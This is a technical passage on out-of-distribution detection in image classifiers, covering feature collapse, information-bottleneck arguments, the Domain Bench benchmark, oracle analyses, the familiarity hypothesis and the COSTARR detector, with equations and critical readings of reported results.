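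Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties like these. This is plausible, but the guarantees are hard to apply in practice. Their algorithms need the size of the gap or the limit on smoothness as an input, and ID data alone don't determine either one. The number of balls needed to cover a region also grows exponentially with its dimension.

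The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. House numbers and photographs of animals may be far apart as images, but that helps a detector that works on a classifier's features only if their features are also far apart.

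## Information a classifier has no reason to keep

An unfamiliar image can end up with familiar features simply because nothing in training rewarded the network for telling the two apart. A linear classifier with two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is enough to show how this happens. It separates dogs ($y = 1$) from cats ($y = -1$) with a single logit,

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where a positive value means dog. Suppose that $x_1$ differs between dogs and cats, while $x_2$ is zero in every training image. The cross-entropy loss on one image is $L = \log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, and its gradient with respect to the second weight is

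$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = -\frac{y \, x_2}{1 + e^{y f(x)}}$$

The factor $x_2$ makes this zero for every training image, so $w_2$ keeps the random value it had at the start.

Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay rate $\lambda$, each step multiplies $w_2$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and no gradient counteracts this. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the weight halves about every 14,000 steps, so its final size depends on how long training lasts.

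Suppose training ends with $w_1 = 3$. A typical dog at $(1, 0)$ has a logit of 3, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.95. An airplane at $(1, 4)$ has the same $x_1$ but a large $x_2$. If weight decay has reduced $w_2$ to zero, the airplane's logit is also 3, so any score computed from the logit is the same for both. If $w_2$ is $-0.5$, the airplane's logit is 1, the probability drops to 0.73 and MSP ranks the airplane as less familiar than the dog. If $w_2$ is 0.5, the logit is 5, the probability rises to 0.99 and MSP ranks the airplane as more familiar. All three classifiers make identical predictions on the training data. The case where $w_2$ is zero is a simple example of feature collapse, in which OOD inputs are mapped to the same features as ID inputs. Some training methods counter this by preserving distances between inputs.

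A feature stuck at a nonzero constant acts as an intercept, because its weight shifts every training logit by the same amount. Training can adjust the weight, but only to reflect how common dogs and cats are, which doesn't show how the classifier should respond when the feature changes.

The corner pixels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are a real example because they are black in every image. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of fitting a network to the digits. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drove the weights on these "dead pixels" close to zero. Bayesian sampling, which averages the predictions of many networks that are consistent with the data, left these weights random because every value fits the data equally well. The same holds for any weighted sum of pixels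 that is zero throughout training.

Noise that lights up the corners therefore has little effect on the ordinary network but disturbs the sampled ones. When Izmailov and colleagues added fog to the digits, one type of Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. They considered the random weights a defect because they wanted predictions that withstand such changes. The same weights might be useful for a detector, since lit corners can't be detected from a network that ignores them.

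### Sufficient and minimal representations

Information theory extends the idea from single weights to whole representations. The entropy $H(z)$ measures uncertainty about the value of $z$, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a constant has none. The mutual information

$$I(x;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid x)$$

measures how far knowing $x$ reduces the uncertainty about $z$. It is zero when the two are independent.

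A representation $z$ of an input $x$ is sufficient for the label $y$ if the input has nothing to add about the label once $z$ is known, or $I(x; y \mid z) = 0$. The full image is always sufficient. A minimal sufficient statistic is a sufficient representation that one can compute from every other sufficient representation, so it contains nothing that the task doesn't need. Naftali Tishby and colleagues turned this preference for brevity into a loss, the information bottleneck:

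$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta \, I(z;y)$$

The first term penalizes each bit of information that $z$ keeps about the input, the second rewards bits about the label, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two.

For example, suppose images show a cat or a dog, by day or by night, with all four combinations equally likely. These are the losses of three possible representations for $\beta = 2$:

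| What $z$ records | $I(x;z)$ | $I(z;y)$ | Sufficient? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes | $-1$ |
| Animal and lighting | 2 bits | 1 bit | Yes | 0 |
| Lighting | 1 bit | 0 bits | No | 1 |

Recording only the animal is best. Lighting costs a bit and is no help with the label.

### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, apply this reasoning to datasets whose images all come from one domain, such as chest X-rays or satellite pictures. They split each input into class features $x_y$, which determine the label, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the image as, say, an X-ray. They assume that $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent and that every training image has the same domain. Their theorem is that any sufficient representation that minimises the information bottleneck loss satisfies

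$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

Knowing that a scan is an X-ray helps distinguish it from a photograph of a cat, but doesn't help a classifier tell one disease from another, so the best compression drops this information. This loss is called domain feature collapse. Training without labels can cause the opposite failure, label blindness, in which the model loses the features that define the classes.

The proof comes down to four steps:

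1. The network computes $z$ from $x$ without randomness, so $H(z \mid x) = 0$ and $I(x;z) = H(z)$.
2. All sufficient representations have the same $I(z;y)$, equal to $I(x;y)$. The second term of the loss is therefore the same for all of them, and the one with the smallest entropy has the lowest loss.
3. The entropy splits into two parts, $H(z) = I(x_y; z) + I(x_d; z \mid x_y)$. In a sufficient representation the first part is at least $I(x;y)$, because the label depends only on the class features.
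4. The label itself is a representation that reaches this minimum, with the second part equal to zero. Any dependence on the domain features makes the second part positive and raises the loss. Since $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent, a second part of zero implies $I(x_d; z) = 0$.

Step 4 also shows that a fully compressed representation, one with the smallest possible entropy, contains only the label. It loses everything else, including the domain and whatever might reveal a new disease. The same would happen with a classifier trained on a varied dataset such as CIFAR-10, so the theorem alone can't explain why detectors would do worse on narrow datasets than on varied ones. Any such difference has to come from incomplete compression.

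Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover incomplete compression. It relates the information in a representation to the lowest error that any predictor using it can achieve. Take a mix of inputs in which half are from the training domain and half are not, and let $d$ record which is which. If a detector gets $d$ wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$H_b(P_e) \ge 1 - I(d;z)$$

where $H_b(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If $z$ holds no information about the domain, every detector errs half the time. If it holds 0.1 bits, no detector can bring the error below about 32%.

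The inequality also turns a detector's measured error into a lower bound on the information in the features, but it gives no upper bound, because a detector with a high error may be making poor use of features that hold plenty of information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments therefore don't establish that $I(x_d; z)$ is zero, although elsewhere in the paper they treat poor detection as a sign of low information.

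### What the theorem leaves open outside the training data

Mutual information depends on the distribution of the inputs, and the theorem concerns the training distribution, in which the domain never changes. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a representation that can detect other domains. For example, a fully compressed representation of X-rays could be extended with one more number, which is 0 for any X-ray and 1 for anything else. This number is always 0 across the training data, so it has no entropy, adds nothing to the loss and shares no information with any other variable. The extended representation meets every condition of the theorem, including $I(x_d; z) = 0$, yet it detects photographs perfectly.

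The linear classifier has the same property. On the training data, $w_2 x_2$ is zero whether $w_2$ is 0 or 5, so we can't determine from the training distribution whether the classifier would respond to an airplane. The theorem does rule out a representation that tracks domain features that vary within the training data, such as differences in X-ray exposure that are unrelated to disease.

Fano's inequality has to be applied to a different distribution, a mixture of X-rays and other images, because with X-rays alone there is no domain to predict. Detection depends on the information in the features under this mixture, which the bottleneck loss on the training data doesn't penalise. The theorem and the inequality use similar symbols for different quantities, so the theorem doesn't establish the small value required for the inequality to imply that detection fails.

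Something other than the bottleneck loss must therefore suppress the response to unfamiliar domains, and weight decay is an obvious candidate. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, analyses a linear network that computes features $z = Ax$ and classifies them, trained with weight decay, which penalises the size of all its weights. Its inputs are $x = y\,a + s$, where $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. If $A$ responds to directions orthogonal to $a$, the penalty grows and the predictions get no better. The best $A$ therefore maps those directions to zero, so an OOD shift along one of them leaves the features unchanged.

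Unlike the theorem, this argument applies to inputs outside the training distribution, because it establishes what the weights are. But it also requires that variation along $a$ be uncorrelated with variation in other directions. If the two are correlated, the network can use the variation in another direction to correct for the variation along $a$, so keeping both helps it classify.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* lists other pressures on deep networks to discard information. For example, data augmentation randomly alters the colours and framing of training images, which trains the network to ignore differences in style. But these are tendencies of particular training procedures, and experiments are needed to measure how strong they are.

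### Whether networks compress their inputs

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, not the bottleneck loss. The idea that it produces compression anyway comes from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks*. They tracked mutual information in small networks during training and reported that the layers first gained information about the label and then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input. They argued that networks generalise well because of this compression.

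Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, traced the second phase, compression, to the activation function. The original experiments used tanh, which flattens out for large positive or negative inputs. Networks with ReLU, the function $\max(0, t)$ that is standard in image classifiers, generalised well without this phase. The debate became heated. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a claim from the public peer review that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

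Estimation was a large part of the problem. If a network without randomness maps every training image to its own feature vector, the features identify the image exactly, and the mutual information stays at its maximum regardless of training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the earlier experiments had grouped activations into bins before computing the information, so they measured a different quantity, which falls when images of the same class cluster together.

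*Information Bottleneck* studied networks whose activations take only a limited number of values, so that the mutual information could be computed exactly instead of estimated. The hidden layers of ReLU networks showed no compression, and tanh networks showed it only in the last hidden layer. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used a different estimator and did find compression in some networks without a saturating activation. This compression varied with the initial weights and grew stronger with a penalty on large weights, much as in the two-feature example.

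In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output, without using mutual information. They tested nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, the share of variance that a linear decoder recovered dropped from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last layer they compared.

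It is unclear whether training caused the loss. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones, fed the layer the same inputs and repeated the measurement. In ResNet-50, the trained layers recovered 0.3 percentage points less variance than the random ones on average. Across all their networks, including four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the difference ranged from 10 points less to 4 points more. The best predictor of loss was how narrow a layer was compared with the variety of its inputs. The test covers one layer at a time, on familiar images, so it doesn't measure how losses add up over a whole network or what happens to images from unfamiliar domains.

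It therefore seems unsafe to assume that classifiers approach the minimal sufficient statistic. There is better support for the weaker claim that they compress the parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task. Saxe and colleagues found that hidden layers do this even though their total information about the input may keep rising. This selective loss is closer to what domain feature collapse requires, although it too concerns features that vary during training.

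### Domain Bench

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, Domain Bench, to test detectors on narrow data. It has 11 datasets: butterfly species, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images (EuroSAT), clothing, food, waste, diseased leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. From each, they removed a random third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this with five different selections. The removed classes are adjacent OOD data, from the same domain as the training images. The out-of-domain data come from eight other sets: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and chest X-rays.

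They trained three models on each dataset. The first was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the second was DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a large, varied collection of unlabeled images. They then trained both on the new classes with cross-entropy. The third was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other images away.

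The domain filter is a separate first stage that uses an unmodified, frozen copy of DINOv2. It works as follows:

1. Compute the frozen features of every training image, and the distance from each image to its 50th-nearest neighbour among them.
2. Set a threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
3. Flag a new image as OOD if its own distance exceeds the threshold.
4. Otherwise, pass the image to an ordinary detector that uses the features or logits of the trained classifier.

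The table gives the average FPR95, in percent, over ten of the datasets; lower is better. Yang and colleagues left out the rocks dataset, an informative outlier. This FPR95 swaps the usual roles of ID and OOD inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which repeats several of the measurements, defines it as the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs.

| Score | ResNet-50, adjacent | ResNet-50, out-of-domain | DINOv2, out-of-domain | Contrastive ResNet-50, out-of-domain |
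|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8 | 38.9 | 43.0 | – |
| Energy | 65.3 | 41.4 | 37.3 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 34.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 | 25.4 | 32.9 |
| Filter + nearest neighbours | 64.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Filter + Mahalanobis distance | 60.0 | 11.8 | 2.9 | 11.6 |

The contrastive model has no logits, so MSP and energy don't apply to it.

On the colon dataset, ReAct had an FPR95 of 39% for held-out tissue classes but 61% for images from other domains, so it wrongly accepted images such as digits and street scenes more often than unfamiliar tissue. MSP averaged 53% over the eight out-of-domain sets, ranging from 3% for chest X-rays to 96% for textures. The paper's abstract attributes this 53% to MNIST alone, but the figure for MNIST was 38%.

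On the chest X-rays, ReAct had an FPR95 of 41%, while MSP and energy each had about 3% with the same network. Yang and colleagues point out that a pathology classifier might well receive an X-ray by mistake, and they cite the ReAct result as evidence that detectors fail even on nearby domains. The MSP and energy results complicate that argument. Mahalanobis distance was worse than MSP on the X-rays (17%) and far better on the textures (13%), so which score works best again depends on where the OOD inputs lie.

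### How much domain information survives

MSP and Mahalanobis distance use the same fine-tuned ResNet-50, but their average out-of-domain FPR95 is 38.9% and 16.2%, respectively. On an equal mix of ID and OOD inputs, a Mahalanobis detector that misses 5% of the OOD inputs and flags 16.2% of the ID inputs is wrong on 10.6% of all inputs. By Fano's inequality, the features must hold at least 0.51 bits about the domain, of a possible 1 bit. The same calculation for MSP gives only 0.24 bits. The features clearly retain some domain information, and a large part of MSP's failure comes from the score.

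Fine-tuning seems to make domain information harder to use. The clearest comparison is between frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2, both scored with nearest neighbours. Fine-tuning raised FPR95 from 0.9% to 25.4% on out-of-domain inputs but lowered it from 79.7% to 61.9% on held-out classes. One would expect this much worse detection of other domains, and better detection of new classes within the domain, if training had made the features encode the classes more and the domain less.

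The filter's success is weaker evidence for the theory. The filter gets its information from another network, so it would help whether the fine-tuned features had lost information about the domain or the second detector was just using them badly. It is a consistent practical remedy, though. When Yang and colleagues added it to nearest neighbours, out-of-domain detection improved in all five selections of classes, for every dataset and every model. They chose some settings using images from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the test sets, but the improvement is much too broad for this to explain it.

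Results for the filter with Mahalanobis distance are harder to understand. On the fine-tuned ResNet-50, the filter had an FPR95 of 11.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 2.5% with nearest neighbours. On the food images, the figures were 39.1% and 2.3%. These gaps are puzzling because an image that the filter rejects never reaches the second stage, so the choice of second detector should matter little for images from other domains.

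The filter also depends on a clean training set. The rock dataset mixes close-ups of minerals with rock formations in the wild, and one of its examples of marble is a kitchen countertop. Such outliers raised the filter's distance threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue, and out-of-domain FPR95 was 52.5% even with the filter. Moving the threshold from the 99th to the 98th percentile cut this to 27.9%. Nearest neighbours in the same frozen feature space reached 6.6% without a preset threshold, so the features were not the problem. A stricter percentile also flags more ordinary ID images, about 2% of them at the 98th percentile.

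Domain Bench has no varied dataset for comparison, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from training on a single domain. In Sun and colleagues' results, MSP and Mahalanobis distance both did worse with CIFAR-10, a varied training set, than they did on average with Domain Bench's narrow ones. The results aren't directly comparable, because the networks, the OOD data and the direction of the measure all differ, but they don't suggest that varied training data are enough to make detectors work well.

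*Beyond the Class Subspace* uses effective rank to measure collapse in the features themselves. Effective rank estimates how many directions the features vary in, based on how evenly the variance is spread. If every image of a class had the same features, the features of $C$ classes would vary in at most $C - 1$ directions. Yang and colleagues (2026) computed the effective rank of the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 on eight of the narrow datasets. On six of them, it was close to the number of classes. For colon tissue, with six training classes, it was 5.2, and differences between images of the same class made up less than 1% of the variance.

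Even so, in 38 of 40 trained networks, the features of OOD inputs from unfamiliar domains extended further outside the main directions of variation than those of ID inputs did. Gradient descent had concentrated the variation among training images into a few directions without fully removing the network's response to other images.

The degree of collapse does not predict detection well from one dataset to another. The kidney tissue dataset had five training classes and an effective rank of 5.3, a severe collapse, but Mahalanobis distance had an out-of-domain FPR95 of only 3.8%. The rock dataset, also with five classes, had an effective rank of 308 and an FPR95 of 44.2%. The theory would suggest the opposite, but the comparison isn't clean, since the rock classifier was trained on about 1,200 images and was right only two thirds of the time, while the tissue classifier had over 100,000 images.

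A more direct test is to change the training objective and keep the dataset the same. *Beyond the Class Subspace* adds a second task during training. A frozen DINOv2 computes features for each training image, a projection removes the directions that separate the class averages, and the classifier must predict what remains as well as the label. The extra task is dropped after training. On ResNet-50, it lowered the out-of-domain FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9%, averaged over the eight datasets, and raised the effective rank on seven of them. Average classification accuracy also rose slightly. The gain fits the idea that cross-entropy does too little to make the network keep domain information. It may also reflect what DINOv2 learned from its own, far more varied training images and the narrow datasets could not have supplied.

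## Differences present in the features but missed by the score

A detector that uses a classifier's features can fail because ID and OOD inputs have overlapping features, or because their features differ in directions that the score gives little weight. A better score is enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires different features.

Suppose a network computes 512 features. On ID inputs they vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. OOD inputs differ only in the first feature, which has a mean of 3. A score based on that feature alone has an AUROC of 0.983. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squares of all 512 features, and its AUROC is only about 0.58. The shift adds 9 to the squared distance on average, but chance variation in the features gives the total a standard deviation of 32. With 32 features instead of 512, the AUROC would be about 0.76.

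### The oracle decomposition

Li and colleagues measured how much each failure contributes to the errors of Mahalanobis distance. They used four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The OOD data came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. For each pairing of a network with an OOD dataset, the method has four steps:

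1. Train a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate ID features from OOD features, and compute its AUROC on held-out features, $A_{\text{oracle}}$.
2. Compute the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance, $A_{\text{Maha}}$, which uses ID data only.
3. Run principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on the ID and OOD features together. Keep the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gives Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC, $A_{\text{PCA}}$.
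4. Split the total error into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Choosing the components raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Even the oracle had some error on the harder datasets, and it also had some when Li and colleagues repeated the test on larger pretrained models.

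The size of the "irrelevant features" part depends on the choice of components. Principal components are the directions in which the pooled features vary most, but ID and OOD inputs may differ most in other directions, so a better choice might increase the gain. However, picking the best of four numbers by the final AUROC makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on fresh data.

The useful directions were specific to the OOD data. On ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved the detection of ImageNet-OOD but made the detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. If dropping minor components helped simply by removing noise, which would not require any OOD data, the same components should have helped with every OOD dataset.

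*Decodable but Not Detectable* offers a further reason why Mahalanobis distance can weight directions badly. Take the directions $v_i$ in which ID features vary independently, with variances $\lambda_i$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the OOD and ID means. The squared Mahalanobis length of this difference is

$$\Delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \Delta = \sum_i \frac{(\Delta \cdot v_i)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

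Euclidean distance leaves out the division by $\lambda_i$, so directions with high variance count for more. In the 512-feature example, suppose the informative feature has ten times the standard deviation of the others and still shifts by three of its own standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance rescales every feature, so its AUROC stays at 0.58, while the AUROC of Euclidean distance rises above 0.95. If the informative feature instead has a tenth of the others' standard deviation, the AUROC of Euclidean distance drops to 0.50. ID data show how much each feature varies but not which features will shift.

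The paper tested this on a set of 77 numbers that record how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. In four settings, an average of 86% to 94% of the squared shift lay in the 10% of directions with the highest variance. Moving the distance from Mahalanobis towards Euclidean raised AUROC by up to 0.08 in most settings but lowered it slightly in a few. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that using a cruder covariance matrix improved detection of ImageNet-OOD, although neither result shows that Euclidean distance is the right choice for OOD data in general.

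### Is the oracle's error irreducible?

Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, a plot of the first two principal components showed the dogs almost entirely on top of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

The example makes overlap plausible but doesn't prove it, because both the plot and the distance could miss a difference in some minor direction. A linear oracle on the same features would be a stronger test. If it succeeded, the features would have to contain the difference, but its failure wouldn't rule one out, because a nonlinear detector might still succeed.

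Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong. As with raw inputs, the best possible score is a likelihood ratio, in this case the OOD density of the features divided by their ID density. A linear score can match it if both sets of features are Gaussian with the same covariance, but not in general. Suppose the features of two known classes lie at opposite ends of a line and those of an unknown class lie midway between them. Any linear score then ranks half of the ID inputs above the OOD inputs and half below, so its AUROC is 0.5, whereas distance from the midpoint separates them perfectly. A detector can also use an earlier layer or a second network, as the domain filter does.

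Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, trained ResNet-34 classifiers on six classes of CIFAR-10 or 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and used the remaining classes as unknowns. A nonlinear oracle, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, then learned to separate known from unknown classes using the classifiers' features for examples of both. Garrepalli compared the oracle with the max logit detector, which uses the largest logit, $\max_k f_k(x)$. To see how much the oracle's score could rise with better features, Garrepalli also trained new networks on all the classes, including the unknown ones and the test images. The table gives the average AUROC.

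| Known classes | Training task | Max logit | Oracle | Oracle, after training on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | Classify | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | Classify and reconstruct the image | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| 80 of CIFAR-100 | Classify | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| 80 of CIFAR-100 | Classify and reconstruct the image | 0.724 | 0.825 | 0.845 |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, max logit reached an AUROC of 0.776, which was 0.129 below the oracle's 0.905 on the same features. Better features could have added another 0.082. Training the network to reconstruct its input as well raised the oracle's AUROC to 0.983 but max logit's only to 0.787, because the features now contained far more of the relevant information but almost none of it was reflected in the max logit score.

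On CIFAR-100, the oracle reached an AUROC of only 0.809 even after the network had trained on the unknown classes. The cause may be the network, the small images or the forest itself. Garrepalli treats the oracle's AUROC as an upper limit on what a better score could achieve, but a different classifier might extract more from the same features.

A high AUROC for the oracle doesn't mean that a detector without OOD data can match it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* proves this for Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance by showing that its AUROC depends on the length of the rescaled difference $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta$, not its direction. The oracle learns the direction from labels. In the 512-feature example, Mahalanobis distance would have the same AUROC if any other feature had shifted by 3 instead, while an oracle would find the right feature each time.

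The paper compared linear oracles with ordinary detectors in 19 settings involving images, documents and text. The oracle's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00. The gap to the best ordinary detector was 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near-OOD data. For a held-out newsgroup about Mac hardware, the gap was 0.29 (0.882 for the oracle and 0.595 for the best detector). An earlier version reported that the gap grows as the OOD data get closer to the ID data. The paper retracts this claim because the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

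In one setting, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.940 and the linear oracle only 0.918, but the oracle used the 77 response measurements while Mahalanobis distance used the network's ordinary features. The result shows that an oracle's error is a limit only for methods that use the same inputs as the oracle. It isn't evidence that a distance can beat a linear oracle on the same features.

### Missing familiar features

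Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that max logit works mainly because unknown objects lack the features of known classes, not because the network detects anything new in the image. For instance, a network trained on animals may have features for fur, eyes and paws. A bicycle activates few of them, so every logit is low even if the network has no feature for wheels.

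Images of unknown classes tend to produce shorter feature vectors. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features had an activation above 1. The average was about ten for images of the known classes and six for images of the four unknown classes.

They then tested whether the missing features belong to the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight object classes from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and added matching images from ImageNet. They held out seven other classes. In test images of the eight known classes, they blurred the object and left the background sharp. They called a feature a presence feature if blurring lowered its average activation, and an absence feature if blurring raised it.

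Each feature contributes its activation times its weight to a logit. The drop in the logit of class $k$ on a novel image $x$ is therefore a sum over features,

$$\sum_j \left( \bar{c}_{jk} - w_{jk} h_j(x) \right)$$

where $\bar{c}_{jk}$ is the average contribution of feature $j$ on known images of that class. On the image with the lowest max logit, presence features with positive weights accounted for 6.2 of the drop and absence features with negative weights for 1.1. All the other presence and absence features accounted for less than 0.2. Across the 857 novel images, presence features with positive weights explained virtually all of the variation in the score. On the images that looked most familiar, these features contributed more than they did on an average known image.

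This is good evidence about where the drop comes from, although arithmetic partly guarantees the result. A high logit comes mostly from active features with positive weights, so a low logit usually means those features are less active. The detector was also mediocre in this test, with an AUROC of 0.671.

Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions of the hypothesis:

- **Max logit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, because it considers only the features relevant to each class. It did on all five benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.732 against 0.515 on the harder of two ImageNet tests.
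- **Hiding a known object should make it look novel.** Blurring the known objects and leaving the novel ones sharp reduced AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- **Training on extra classes should help**, because the network learns more specific features. With ten known and ten unknown classes of CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC of max logit from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the ten known logits.

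The blurring result supports the hypothesis most directly, because the blurred objects contained nothing new. The comparison with Mahalanobis distance is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues' account of irrelevant features predicts the same outcome. After training on extra classes, novel images still activated fewer features than known ones, and Mahalanobis distance still performed poorly, at 0.588. This suggests that the training did not work by giving the network features that respond to novel objects.

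Dietterich and Guyer suggest that relying on familiarity may be inherent to learning from data without the novel classes. Garrepalli's oracle shows that max logit is far from the best use of the features, but this doesn't refute their hypothesis, because the forest might have been using a more detailed pattern of which familiar features were missing.

The hypothesis also explains why the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment were hard to detect, since dogs have many of the features the network learned to associate with cats. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes this as a "familiarity trap", in which a classifier tends to assign new categories to similar known ones with high confidence. Dietterich and Guyer expect a similar failure when a known and a novel object appear in the same picture, because the known object alone can keep the largest logit high. They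 suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to measure new content directly. They use a B-cos network, whose whole computation on a given input $x$ reduces to a single linear map. The weights of this map, $\theta(x)$, serve as an explanation of the output, and training encourages them to line up with the parts of the input that the network uses. Their novelty score is

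$$1 - \cos(\theta(x), x)$$

which is high if much of the input plays no part in the explanation. For new types of object they apply the same formula to the activations of a later layer instead of to pixels. They add this score to an ordinary distance from the training features.

Across eight anomaly-detection benchmarks, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.938 for the next best system. Results on individual datasets were mixed. On MVTec, a collection of industrial parts with small defects, it scored 0.893, while a specialised method scored 0.991. These comparisons are between whole systems, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the novelty score. The network also trains on artificial outliers, which give it information that a classifier trained only on ID classes lacks.

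### Signals suppressed by small weights

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose the attenuation hypothesis, which is that small weights in the classifier's last layer help separate the known classes but discard information that could reveal an unknown one. The logit of class $j$ is the sum of the products $h_i(x) w_{ji}$, plus a constant, so an unusual value of a feature barely changes the logit if that feature's weight is close to zero. A good detector should therefore use the features both before and after multiplication by the weights.

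A classifier with 512 features and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. A change along one of these directions doesn't affect MSP, energy or max logit, however large it is, but a distance measured between features can still detect it. A small weight for one class is less serious than having no effect on any logit, because the same feature may have a large weight for another class.

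COSTARR, the detector built on this hypothesis, first finds the class $m$ with the largest logit. It then joins the features and their products with the weights of that class into one long vector,

$$C_m(x) = [\,h(x),\; h(x) \odot w_m\,]$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. The score compares this vector with its average $\mu_m$ over correctly classified training images of the class:

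$$s(x) = \lambda(x) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(C_m(x), \mu_m)\right)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In an example with one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for unknown images that the network had assigned to the class. The average COSTARR score was 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five networks trained on ImageNet and four OOD datasets. They chose each detector's threshold on separate validation images, both known and unknown, and measured overall accuracy at that threshold. COSTARR had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of network and dataset, by margins of 0.001 to 0.053. Two of the datasets, Textures and OpenImage-O, have about 20% overlap with ImageNet's classes. NINCO is a cleaner test because Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues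 designed it to avoid such overlap. On NINCO, COSTARR led the next best method by 0.018 on ResNet-50 and by 0.030 on Hiera-H, a large transformer.

Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of the score one at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows the results on NINCO. Each result is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images both accepted and classified correctly against the share of unknown images accepted, and higher is better.

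| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt V2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of products only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of both | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

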